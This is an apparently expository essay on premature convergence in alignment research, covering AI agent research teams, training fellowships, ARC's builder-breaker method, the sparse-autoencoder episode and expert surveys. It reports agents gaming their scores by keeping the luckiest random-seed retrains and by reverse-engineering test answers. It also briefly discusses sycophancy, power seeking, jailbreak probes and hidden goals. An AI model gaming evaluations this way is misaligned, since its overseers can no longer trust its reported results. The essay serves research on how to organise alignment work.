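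The teams with five ideas did start with more variety, at 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for teams sharing one idea, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were at about 0.4 bits. The researchers calculated variety over eleven successive methods at a time, and 0.4 bits is roughly the value when ten of the eleven come from one family.

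The agents started from five different ideas, but their searches soon became similar, much as groups told to delay their solutions may not actually delay them. The experiment is good evidence that starting from different human proposals doesn't help under these conditions, but it did not test what would happen if the searches stayed different.

### Had the agents converged too soon?

For each failure, the agents usually settled on one kind of training. The most extreme example Anthropic gives is sycophancy, where 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from the published literature.

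The agents did switch methods after another began to score higher. In their work on jailbreaks and on models concealing uncertainty, they began with ordinary fine-tuning on examples, then moved around the middle of the run to preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

Some evidence also suggests that the agents had settled on a good approach to sycophancy. In separate runs, Chen and colleagues restricted the training objectives that the agents could use. Teams limited to plain fine-tuning closed at most 6% of the gap, even when they could construct any training data, while the unrestricted team closed 26%. A team that could also use one form of self-distillation, in which the model learns to stay close to the outputs of a frozen copy of itself, closed 19%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the differences are large.

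The results were less reassuring when the researchers added a novelty filter. They repeated the search for two failures, with an AI judge rejecting any proposal it did not rate as surprising enough. On sycophancy, the best method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% in an unfiltered run of similar length. On power seeking, the best method closed 41% in both runs.

The results changed when the researchers tested the winning methods with Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another through conversation. The novel method for reducing power seeking was much safer than the conventional one, but the novel method for reducing sycophancy was worse than the conventional one and barely better than no training. The conventional search had therefore missed something valuable on power seeking but not, by this test, on sycophancy. A team that looked only at its scores would have concluded the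 opposite. There was only one filtered run for each behavior, so chance may explain part of the pattern.

When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum from one sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Scores varied by more than this between repeats of the same condition, so the drop is only weak evidence that contact helps the search. Some network experiments on people found that less contact helped. A run without internet access but with a stored literature review closed 29.4%, more than the unrestricted run, which also suggests that chance contributes a lot to the scores.

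### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | One, on which published methods did poorly | Ten, all widely studied |
| Agents per team | Nine, Claude Opus 4.6 | Five, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Shared literature review | No | Yes |
| Starting points | Vague directions | Detailed human proposals |
| Variety from different starts | Lasted | Soon disappeared |
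| Teams per condition | 1 | 7 or 30 |
| Effect on score | Faster and higher | None detected |

How much it helps to spread agents across different approaches probably depends on the problem. Suppose the best approach belongs to one of eleven families, and nobody knows which. Nine agents working on nine different families have an 82% chance of including the right one, while nine agents working on only three families have a 27% chance. But if the family most favoured in the literature is right 80% of the time, nine agents who all choose it do almost as well as nine who spread out, and they can put nine times as much work into it. A published technique worked for sycophancy, but the best published method for weak-to-strong training recovered less than a quarter of the gap.

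The literature review gave every agent a broad set of ideas, which may have left less for human proposals to add. It also showed every agent which techniques were popular, and Chen and colleagues think the dominant literature drove the convergence. When they tested removing the review, they measured only the score, so their results cannot separate these effects.

The newer model may also need less help, because an agent that is better at recognising a failing approach can start anywhere and still reach a good one. The switches on jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty are consistent with this, but nobody seems to have run both models on the same problem with and without directions.

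The difference between vague and specific starting points is perhaps the most useful one for someone organising a team. An agent can test a detailed proposal, find that another method scores higher and drop it. A direction such as "use interpretability tools" is much harder to refute, so an agent may keep finding new things to try within it. This would explain why variety lasted in one study and not in the other. It also fits the finding during development that specific ideas did badly even though Claude had written them.

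Outside these two studies, *FML-bench* (2025), a set of machine-learning research tasks, gives partial support to each side. Among agent designs using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. When the same design used different models, breadth of exploration was not decisive, and the models' reasoning and coding ability also mattered. These are correlations, and designs that explore more widely may be better in other ways.

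Neither Anthropic result appears to have been independently replicated, and two people worked on both studies. A direct test would give some teams of agents vague directions on jailbreaks and compare them with undirected teams. Chen and colleagues put the cost of running an agent at about $4 an hour, excluding the hardware for training. At that rate, seven five-agent teams working for 48 hours would cost about $6,700, so researchers could afford enough teams to distinguish an effect from luck.

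### How similar AI-generated ideas are

Copies of one model have the same training, so they tend to produce the same ideas. Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) cites research that found similar outputs across more than 70 models and attributed the similarity to training on human feedback, which most developers use.

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, compared 219,655 AI-generated research ideas with human papers from the same 155 research areas. They measured variety by how far apart the ideas were in meaning. The average distance was 0.554 for the AI ideas, 7.5% lower than the 0.599 for the human papers. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, so mixing models closed only about a third of the gap.

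The AI ideas also stayed closer to the agents' starting papers than later human research did. The agents' instructions asked for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before", but the ideas were still less varied than human research. Part of the difference may come from comparing proposals with published papers, which have gone through months of work and revision.

Working separately does not benefit AI models in the same way as people, because people bring different histories to a question and separate sessions of one model do not. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), researchers asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, for product ideas. Variety fell sharply when they used a separate session for each idea. This is probably because each session begins with the model's most likely answer, while a model that has already listed ten ideas can avoid repeating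 them.

Giving the model different personas and constraints increased variety. Having a person identify the problem and the model propose the solution also increased variety, and came second among all the strategies tested. People working without AI still had the most varied ideas. An alignment team could therefore write its own ideas and problem statements before using AI in a brainstorming session. This would also keep the team from fixating on the model's typical suggestions.

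A team may not notice when its agents' ideas narrow. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed agents that repeatedly edited a training program's code and kept whatever raised its score. Over 500 rounds, the text of the edits stayed as varied as before, but the number of different kinds of change fell by 50% to 70% as the agents increasingly repeated the few that reliably raised the score. By round 300, the agents' scores overstated the improvement on separate tests by a factor of 2.0 to 2.6.

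He and colleagues then favoured neglected kinds of change, blocked near-repeats, and undid recent work whenever the score and a separate test diverged too far. These measures slowed the narrowing and made the gains more genuine, but did not speed up the search. Undoing recent work corrects misleading gains directly, so the improvement does not show how much the extra variety contributed.

### What the automatic scores leave out

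Both Anthropic studies used problems that a computer could score. An agent with a reliable score can try 150 methods, discard nearly all of them and keep the best. Without a score, alignment researchers would find it as hard to pick the best ideas as the groups in the brainstorming experiments did. Agents can also exploit a score. In the first study, some retrained a model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result, and others worked out the answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and seeing how the score changed.

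Varied tests may matter as much as varied ideas. Chen and colleagues had three teams each optimise for a single jailbreak test. Every team improved on its own test, but its winning method made almost no difference, on average, on the three tests it had not seen. A human team that judges every approach by one evaluation could likewise choose a method that does little on other tests, however many approaches it tries.

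An idea that scores well in a small experiment may also do little for a real system. The first study's best idea scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding. When the researchers tried another of the leading ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production tools, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspected that their measure of the model's preferences was too crude. The second study had more success at this scale. Its agents closed 65% of the safety gap on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 72% for the released model. They searched on the large model directly, so they did not have to transfer a method from a smaller one.

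Agents also differ from people in ways that affect how they converge. An agent can drop a method within the hour, unlike a researcher who has built a career on probes. But researchers usually differ more from one another than copies of a model do. Assigning vague directions to nine agents adds variety they lack. With nine people, a lead may mostly need to protect the variety they already have, and can start by asking each of them which direction they would choose.

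## Alignment teams and training programmes

The direction a researcher chooses often depends on who trained them. In 2022 Conjecture, an alignment company, tried to weaken this influence with Refine, a three-month programme for people who might develop research agendas unlike any already in the field.

### Refine

Adam Shimi, who designed and ran Refine, explained its rationale in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). Most newcomers to theoretical alignment work learn from an established researcher and absorb that researcher's view of the problem, which makes it hard for them to explore a very different approach later. Newcomers who work alone avoid this but get almost no feedback.

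Shimi therefore acted as a generalist mentor who would look for the value and the flaws in any idea without steering it towards a particular agenda. Five participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and how alignment researchers reason. They then spent ten weeks generating ideas and discussing their assumptions and limits. If an idea seemed worth extending, they continued with it. Otherwise, they wrote up what they had learned and started another.

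In Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi later scored the programme 0 out of 5 on its original aim. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still working out an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment directly.

Shimi blamed recruitment, selection and training. Conjecture had advertised Refine on websites and chat groups that already attracted people interested in alignment, so linguists and sociologists were unlikely to apply. Selection was not strict enough about the traits that independent research requires, such as generating one's own ideas and coping with uncertainty. The programme consisted mostly of feedback and discussions of Shimi's own theories, but participants would have learned faster from explicit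 exercises, a survey of the field and looking early on for flaws in existing accounts of the problem.

The design may also have steered participants towards existing ideas. They began by reading posts by five established researchers. Two of these researchers, along with three other established researchers, agreed to judge some of the results. The posts gave participants examples to imitate, although choosing five different views probably reduced the risk of fixation. People who expect established researchers to judge their work may prefer ideas that those researchers will recognise.

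The participants did benefit. They published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, met many other researchers and, according to Shimi, gained a deep understanding of the problem. All five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done.

One commenter later called Shimi's verdict a bit harsh, arguing that even a perfectly run programme would seldom produce a genuinely new direction and that its most common successes would be variations on existing approaches. The commenter also thought three months was clearly too short. Some of this leniency is justified because the group was small. If each participant had a 10% chance of founding a new approach, a group of five would still produce none 59% of the time. The result is strong evidence only against success rates of about 45% or more. Without a comparison group, it also cannot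 show whether generalist mentoring helped or hurt.

Shimi also came to doubt the aim of training people to find new directions, because it leaves the hardest question, what would solve alignment, to the next generation. Shimi thought this might make sense with more time, or for someone with no ideas of their own, but had a plan for working on the question directly and thought other people were better at running programmes. Conjecture planned no second cohort. Shimi's reasons for stopping were good, but they don't show that the field has enough directions.

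### Mentors and other disciplines

MATS, a research fellowship, trains people in the way Shimi wanted to avoid, organising fellows and mentors into streams that each share a research agenda. Its summer 2026 programme had places for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and MATS now runs three cohorts a year.

In the largest of these streams, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects at the start of the summer, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows have about a week to try projects before stating their preferences, and whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor. The trial week is a good safeguard because fellows can drop a project before committing the summer to it. But they hear well-known researchers' ideas first, which may narrow their own. MATS could ask fellows to write down a few ideas before the pitches, much as the hybrid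 groups in the brainstorming experiments worked alone before meeting.

Selection also favours people who already fit an agenda. About 2,200 people applied for the summer cohort, according to an analysis of MATS admissions. For experimental research, the analysis bases half of an applicant's score on research skills, but multiplies the research-skills score by 0.6 if the applicant's experience is distant from the chosen streams. An applicant who scores 90 for research skills therefore loses 18 points out of 100 overall. This penalty is reasonable when fellows have ten to twelve weeks to produce results, but it screens out some of the people most likely to bring unfamiliar ideas. In its call for the autumn cohort, MATS nevertheless invited applications from people the usual routes miss, including technical researchers with no machine-learning experience.

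Mentorship does not necessarily narrow the field, because 100 mentors can teach many agendas even if each fellow learns only one. Narrowing is more likely if most mentors come from a few popular areas, because their fellows may later become mentors themselves. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. The programme therefore supplies the field with researchers, but this figure does not measure how many of them started anything new.

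PIBBSS, a fellowship that began in 2022, seeks variety by recruiting from other disciplines. Its first 20 fellows included philosophers, neuroscientists, physicists, biologists and economists, and worked with 14 mentors from alignment. The organisers judged that at least six to ten fellows made interesting progress. They were less happy with the written output, partly because fellows with academic careers preferred to work towards papers instead of posting early results. Fellows from some fields also knew too little machine learning to connect their ideas to current systems. The organisers had trouble attracting legal and political theorists.

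PIBBSS has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt) and still pairs fellows with mentors in AI safety. Its first winter fellowship, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, is for about 20 researchers. The fields the organisation lists for this fellowship include linguistics and political theory.

Refine changed the mentoring but recruited from the usual communities, and PIBBSS kept alignment mentors when it changed the recruitment. Neither programme tested what would happen if people from distant fields worked with a generalist mentor. The PIBBSS organisers considered running part of a later programme with less mentoring, mainly because mentors are scarce.

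### Proposing a method and breaking it

Some alignment groups already work in ways that resemble the protocols tested elsewhere. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group, treats research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to train a model and a "breaker" looks for a case in which it would fail.

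Their example is an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve plans whose predicted video looks good. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake would also look good. To predict the video correctly, the AI must have information about the fake, so the researchers want to train it to answer questions honestly about what the camera misses. The first rounds went roughly as follows:

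| Builder's proposal | Breaker's case |
|---|---|
| Train the model on easy questions that people can answer reliably | The model learns to predict what a person watching the video would believe, which gives the same answers during training |
| Have one person plan tricks that fool other people, then label what really happened | The model learns to reason as well as it can with human concepts, and misses tricks that no person could understand |
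| Use AI assistants to extend what people understand | Training may find useful facts more cheaply than assistants can explain them, so some tricks still escape people |

The breaker's case can be unlikely, but it must be a clear failure, in which the model understands the question and has the information to answer correctly, yet gives a plainly wrong answer. The builder can object that the case is inconsistent or implausible. If the objection holds, the breaker needs a new case. Otherwise, the builder needs a new proposal.

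In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes considering several proposals at once, along with a story of how each might fail. When no such story comes to mind, Christiano adds detail to the proposal, because flaws are easier to find in a detailed plan. When every proposal has failed, Christiano looks for what the failures have in common.

This method breaks Maier's rule, since it begins with a solution. But nobody expects the first proposal to survive, so people have less reason to get attached to it, and they learn something about the problem from each failure. One decisive objection is also enough to reject a proposal, whereas it would lower a valence index by only one point.

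The main drawback is the strict standard. In Irving's Basinland, where partial solutions add up, a breaker could reject many useful ones. Christiano and colleagues defend the standard by arguing that a method suited to human-level systems might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to replace it. Christiano also thought theory had perhaps an even chance of producing no big insights, and recommended doing experiments in parallel.

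The game also leaves the choice of problem unexamined, because the builder and the breaker both accept it. Inviting outsiders can help. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered money for new training strategies after ARC had found a counterexample to each of its own, though it still asked for solutions to the same problem.

ARC's agenda has since changed. Its researchers now analyse a model's internal workings to estimate how often it would fail catastrophically, without waiting to see such failures. In a recent account published by ARC, one of them says that simple worked examples would be a huge win for one part of the plan and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag". Other teams could also state what would count against their plans, and set a date for checking.

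Anthropic's alignment team came closer to starting with problems when it compiled a list of research directions in 2025. According to *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, team members described open problems or directions they considered important, and the organisers sorted these into categories afterwards. If the categories had come first, people might have written only what fitted them. The final list has a miscellaneous section for topics that fitted nowhere else, such as making a model unlearn dangerous information.

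This resembles the nominal group technique, in which people write down ideas silently and then pool them, but Anthropic does not say whether people wrote without seeing one another's entries. The contributors also worked on the same team and probably shared many assumptions. Anthropic compares the list to a "tasting menu" and says it is not comprehensive.

### How interpretability crowded into one method

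Researchers recently crowded into work on sparse autoencoders and then reconsidered the approach. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Researchers hoped that each feature would match a concept people understand, so that they could tell which concepts a model was using.

In an April 2024 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling up sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and doing basic science on them. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, SAEs were the field's hot topic for a year and a half, yet few studies rigorously compared them with standard methods. Researchers mostly measured how well the features reconstructed a model's activity.

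In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes, a much simpler tool, for detecting harmful requests in prompts. They trained both methods on about 4,000 examples and then tested them on new datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected sparse autoencoders to do better on the new datasets because a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

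Ordinary probes detected the harmful requests almost perfectly, even with the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A probe that used a single feature from a sparse autoencoder could not fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features fitted them but did distinctly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

The comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders, because the team had used them to find and remove misleading patterns in the data that the ordinary probes might otherwise have relied on. One critic also objected that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few concepts, which is not really about sparse autoencoders.

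Smith and colleagues said that this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had found similar problems. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for example, reports that adding sparse autoencoders to a set of simple methods did not consistently improve performance. Several such results are stronger evidence than one. Suppose that sparse autoencoders would lose a given comparison 40% of the time if they were a major advance, and 90% of the time if they were not. Someone who starts at even odds should lower the probability of a major advance to 31% after one loss, and to 4% after four independent losses. Real comparisons share models and techniques, so four of them provide less evidence than this.

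*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied sparse autoencoders to models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the usual interpretability scores were similar to those for trained models. Teams could therefore have improved their scores for months without learning whether they understood a model any better.

The Google DeepMind team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, described the change in a talk that December. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said of the first half of 2024, "I honestly don't think I learned that much". The team made more progress once it asked what the method could do. Sparse autoencoders proved good at suggesting explanations for behaviour nobody understood, but worse than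 simple tools at detecting a concept researchers could already name.

Researchers disagreed about what to do next. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* called on other researchers to choose problems that matter for safety and measure progress with practical tasks. Leo Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the older goal of fully understanding how a model works was far from dead. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposed a third approach that borrows from both. Researchers seem to have returned to pursuing a range of approaches after the failure, although a few essays do not show what most of them chose to work on.

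Researchers made one avoidable mistake, which was to run the decisive comparison so late. Linear probes were already a common tool, and the comparison needed only a few thousand prompts. But the outcome doesn't show whether working on sparse autoencoders was a bad decision at the time. A method with a small chance of making models readable may deserve a large investment, and if it had succeeded, the same crowding would now look like good judgement. Nobody knows what the same researchers would have found by working on something else.

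### A session for a research team

A team of six to eight people could apply these lessons and the earlier experiments in a session of 2 hours and 40 minutes. Some steps have much better evidence than others, and no published trial seems to have tested the whole sequence on an alignment team. The timings are all based on judgement.

| Step | Minutes | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Write problem statements privately | 15 | Good evidence for silent writing, weak evidence for restating problems |
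| Read all the statements, without names | 15 | Hidden-profile experiments; judgement for removing names |
| Agree on symptoms and tests | 35 | Mostly judgement |
| Break | 10 | Judgement |
| Write proposals privately | 15 | Brainstorming experiments |
| Discuss and criticise proposals, leader last | 30 | Experiments on stated preferences and criticism; judgement for the leader |
| Find a second solution | 25 | Maier and Hoffman's experiments |
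| Rate privately, choose trials and set a review date | 15 | Some evidence for private ratings; judgement for the date |

Someone with no favoured proposal, perhaps a colleague from another team, should run the session. They should ask an outsider to check the opening question, which might be "What stops us from knowing whether this model hides its goals?"

**Problem statements.** Each person writes two or three versions of the problem, with the evidence for each and any relevant facts that colleagues may not know. One member might write that the model seems to recognise when it is being tested. Another might write that the team has never seen a model with a hidden goal, so it cannot tell whether its tools would find one.

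**Pooling.** The facilitator puts everything the members wrote in one document, without names or edits, and everyone reads it before anyone speaks. In the hidden-profile experiments, people made much better choices when they read all the facts before forming a preference. Removing names may help a junior member's statement get a fair reading, but colleagues in a small team will often guess who wrote what.

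**Symptoms and tests.** The team agrees on what it has observed, lists disputed observations separately, and decides what result would show that the problem is solved. If the problem is detecting hidden goals, a method might have to find goals that another group has planted in unfamiliar models. It should also have to beat the simplest alternative, such as asking the model directly. The argument for this comparison comes from work on sparse autoencoders, not from an experiment on research groups.

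**Private proposals.** Each person writes at least two proposals and the main assumption behind each.

**Discussion.** Members take turns presenting one proposal each, without saying which they prefer. After each presentation, someone else has up to five minutes to describe a case in which the proposal would fail, as ARC's breaker does. A team of eight will not have time to discuss every proposal, so it can merge obvious duplicates and leave the rest on the list. Everyone then votes privately for a provisional favourite. The leader shares relevant facts throughout but gives an opinion only after this vote. This rule for the leader is an extrapolation from experiments on students of equal status.

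The team sets its favourite solution aside and looks for a second one that would still work if the favourite's main assumption were false. Requiring a different assumption is a judgement call, meant to stop the team from offering a slight variation on the first solution.

**Choice and review.** Members rate both solutions and anything else on the list. The facilitator looks at the individual ratings as well as the totals. Unless one option is clearly better, the team runs a short trial of each of the top two and writes down what result would make it stop. Nanda's team aims to check after two weeks whether an open-ended investigation has found something true and useful, and changes course if it hasn't. Two weeks is a sensible default for small experiments.

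The review is only useful if the team can still change its mind. Someone who did not run the trial should present the results, and the team should reread the disputed observations from the first session. If the team finds that it misunderstood the problem, it should repeat the first half before choosing again.

### When to skip the session

The session takes about 21 person-hours for a group of eight. If the group is choosing a three-month project for all eight people, that is roughly 0.6% of the project's total time, so even a small improvement in the choice would make up for the time spent. But if two people could fix the problem in two days, the session would take two-thirds as many person-hours as the work itself.

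A team should therefore skip it for well-specified tasks, such as repeating a published experiment or repairing code that fails a clear test, and when a quick experiment could settle the question. Three people who disagree about whether a probe works on a new model can learn more by trying it that afternoon than by writing about it. AI agents can now run some experiments quickly, so more questions can be settled this way. But if the team cannot agree on what a result would mean, the experiment will settle little, and the team can hold just the 35-minute discussion of symptoms and tests.

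Urgent problems also come first. If a deployed model has started deleting users' files, the team should immediately remove its access and then fix whatever it can. The team can hold the session once the files are safe and it has to decide whether the cause was a faulty tool, a poor test or something about how the model was trained.

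## Agenda-setting workshops and expert surveys

A team that picks the wrong problem loses a few months, but a shared agenda can send many teams and funders in the same direction at once. Its organisers usually want to find out what experts agree on. To avoid premature convergence, they also need to let people propose approaches that were on nobody's list and give those approaches a fair chance of reaching the final document.

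### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical AI safety research. They included staff of competing AI developers, academics from China and the United States, and government officials. A committee of eight drafted the resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), from about a dozen existing lists of priorities and the International AI Safety Report, a review backed by 33 governments. All the participants could comment on the draft, and the organisers revised it several times in response to written and spoken feedback, looking for "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers".

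Participants could suggest topics, so a new approach could in principle have been added. But someone would have had to think of it while reading a draft that seemed to cover the whole field, which may be difficult, since designers who see an example tend to reproduce its features. That person would then have had to win broad agreement from people who had just heard of the idea. The published account of the process mentions no votes, so readers cannot tell which topics nearly everyone wanted and which a few people proposed and nobody opposed.

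The agreement is also less independent than one would expect from the number of participants. Yoshua Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and sat on the committee that used it as a starting point. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published one of the earlier lists, and their staff attended the meeting, so it isn't surprising that they recognised the priorities in the draft.

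A second meeting in May 2026 started from the 2025 text. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) made societal resilience, which means preparing society for AI failures and misuse, a main section because incidents had increased. A new companion report covers managing the risks of AI agents. The agenda can therefore respond to events, although societal resilience was already a subsection in 2025.

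Bengio and colleagues are encouraged by the "high level of expert agreement" on priorities. That agreement helps identify work that rival companies and countries can do together, as Boeing and Airbus do when they share safety information. But it is weak evidence that the priorities are right, because the organisers set out to write a text that participants could agree on.

### A survey of 53 specialists

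*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranked the options, which the Singapore organisers had not done. Respondents answered only once and never saw one another's ratings, so it was not a Delphi study, though people sometimes call it one.

The researchers drew up a list of 105 research areas, based largely on a 2024 review of open problems in language-model safety, and refined it with about 15 experts. They then invited 515 researchers, starting with the first authors of papers that illustrated each area. Only 53 responded. They chose the categories they knew about and rated the areas within them from 1 to 5 on two questions:

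- **Importance:** would solving the area's main problems significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage?
- **Tractability:** would an extra $10 million over two years produce significant, measurable progress?

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25. Research on forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Only three people had rated its importance, and all three gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, it would have scored 18.4 and come sixth. The researchers ask readers to treat the results as directional.

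The ranking also leaves out 29 areas that received too few ratings, including every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy. It therefore partly reflects who replied.

Theoretical work ranked low. Several topics in the mathematics of deep learning came near the bottom of the 76 areas, and embedded agency, which concerns how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, came 59th. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the tractability question favours projects that can show results in two years. A theorist who expects a breakthrough to take ten years could honestly give their own field a low score, so the ranking is weak evidence against longer-term funding for theory.

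Averages can also hide strong support. The specialists disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety people can formally verify, an area that ranked 45th. Its twelve tractability ratings averaged 3.33, with a variance of 2.97. Only one combination of whole-number ratings fits both figures: five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. A funder who saw only the average would assume the specialists were lukewarm, when most of them held strong and opposite views.

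Survey respondents named 16 research directions in their written comments that were not on the list, but nobody rated them, so none could appear in the ranking. A second round could have included them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend letting respondents add areas in future versions.

### A Delphi study of AI risks

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a Delphi study on risks rather than research. They asked 272 experts how severe 24 kinds of AI risk were, who was vulnerable to them and who should deal with them.

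The researchers found participants through a database of experts, recommendations from other participants, professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. They acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be more worried about AI than other experts. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people (79%) completed all three. Between rounds, participants saw charts of everyone's ratings along with anonymous comments.

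The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations took no additional measures. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

Saeri and colleagues give no figure for how much answers changed between rounds, so readers cannot tell how much of the final agreement was there from the start. Their published data may let others work this out. Even then, small changes would be hard to interpret, because the later questionnaires were pre-filled with each person's earlier answers. Someone who left an answer unchanged may have been confident in it or just short of time.

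The experts largely agreed on who was extremely vulnerable to a risk, but seldom on who was moderately vulnerable. They also remained sharply divided on how likely the worst outcomes were, especially for risks with no historical precedent, such as AI systems pursuing goals of their own. Saeri and colleagues suggest that better evidence could settle disputes about vulnerability, whereas disputes about responsibility are largely about values. This distinction is useful for setting an agenda because only the disputes about vulnerability call for experiments.

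When asked for their three greatest concerns, the experts spread their choices widely. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 27% chose them.

The list of 24 risks was fixed, and the rating scale did not suit one of them, harm to AI systems that might be sentient. The scale covered only harms such as deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, so experts did not know how to rate harm to the AI itself. Saeri and colleagues left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers that its low ratings did not mean it was unimportant. A survey can therefore include an unusual topic without giving experts a suitable way to rate it.

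A funder also cannot learn from the study which research to support, because the experts did not rate solutions. Even if they are right that dangerous capabilities are among the most severe risks, the funder would still not know whether better tests, probes or limits on training would do most to reduce them. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to compare such measures.

Other organisers could present their results online as MIT's *Delphi findings* does, in interactive charts with the full distribution of answers and the experts' comments. Readers can then check whether an average conceals two opposing camps.

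### Writing problems for outsiders

Through its Alignment Project, the UK's AI Security Institute tried to interest people from other fields in alignment problems, rather than asking alignment specialists to rank solutions. In October 2025 it held a conference for this purpose with FAR.AI, a research organisation.

Irving argued there that researchers from mature fields want well-posed problems, but that many alignment concepts are still vague. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment* proposes writing each problem down concretely, in the language of the discipline that might solve it, and stating what that version leaves out.

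For example, suppose the problem is how people can supervise an AI system whose work is too complex for them to check. One proposed method is debate, in which AI systems criticise each other's answers and a person decides which is right. A complexity theorist could ask which questions a judge with limited time can decide correctly by listening to two much more powerful debaters. This version of the problem omits human judges' fatigue and biases, so the organisers could write another version for cognitive scientists.

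Irving compares these simplified problems to the spherical cows of physics, which are deliberately unrealistic but isolate one feature well enough to study it. Researchers then have to check whether the result still holds in real training, which is messier. Stating at the start what a problem leaves out makes this check easier. It also makes an outsider less likely to spend two years solving a version of the problem that nobody in alignment needs solved.

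Of these four efforts, the Alignment Project had the best chance of finding an approach nobody had listed. An economist who reads a clearly described problem can propose a method that alignment researchers have never heard of, without having to convince a hundred of them that it belongs in a document. But the organisers still choose which problems to write down, so they could miss one that only an outsider would notice.

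In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced the first grants, which went to 60 projects across 8 countries. The whole fund was worth about £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, so the first grants averaged at most £450,000. The government also promised a second round, but by August the programme's website, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, listed applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

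The number of grants does not show how many brought in new ideas. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced that two of its fellows, Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang, had received funding. Both already held Canadian research chairs in AI, so they were not new to AI, though they may have been new to alignment. The first grants are less than ten months old, too recent for their results to be judged. Better early measures would be how many recipients had never worked on alignment and how many are using methods absent from earlier agendas.

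### Why familiar areas do well

O'Brien and colleagues, Saeri and colleagues, and the Singapore organisers all started from lists that drew on earlier work. A familiar approach is more likely to be on such a list, and more people will know enough to rate or defend it. It can therefore do well even if it is no better than the alternatives.

An unfamiliar approach can be left out of a survey's ranking even if the organisers list it. O'Brien and colleagues ranked only areas with at least three ratings. If each of 53 respondents has a 20% chance of knowing an approach well enough to rate it, the approach is almost certain to qualify. If the chance is 2%, it qualifies only 9% of the time, so most new approaches this obscure would be excluded before anyone compared their scores.

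The options that qualify are then ranked by their average score. As in a nominal group vote, an option that everyone finds acceptable can beat one that a few people strongly support, even if those few are the only ones who have tried it.

Inviting more experts makes the averages more stable but does not remove this bias if the new experts know the same things as the old ones. Organisers can reduce it more by keeping the list open and showing who disagrees. A policy Delphi does some of this by questionnaire, while a workshop also gives people time to develop an idea before anyone rates it.

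### A two-day workshop

The following design is for 30 people, about half of them from outside alignment. It combines methods that researchers have mostly tested separately. The hours are estimates based on two eight-hour days.

| Step | Person-hours | Other costs |
|---|---|---|
| Write problem statements | 60 | Some people will drop out |
| Collect and translate the statements | 90 | Delays the agenda by several weeks |
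| Read them and rate the problems privately | 60 | A long reading list |
| Clarify the problems together | 45 | No solutions on the first morning |
| Work in separate subgroups | 165 | Groups may duplicate work |
| Exchange findings | 60 | Interrupts the subgroups |
| Criticise another group's proposals | 75 | Possible friction |
| Rate proposals and discuss disagreements | 75 | Less time to develop the favourites |
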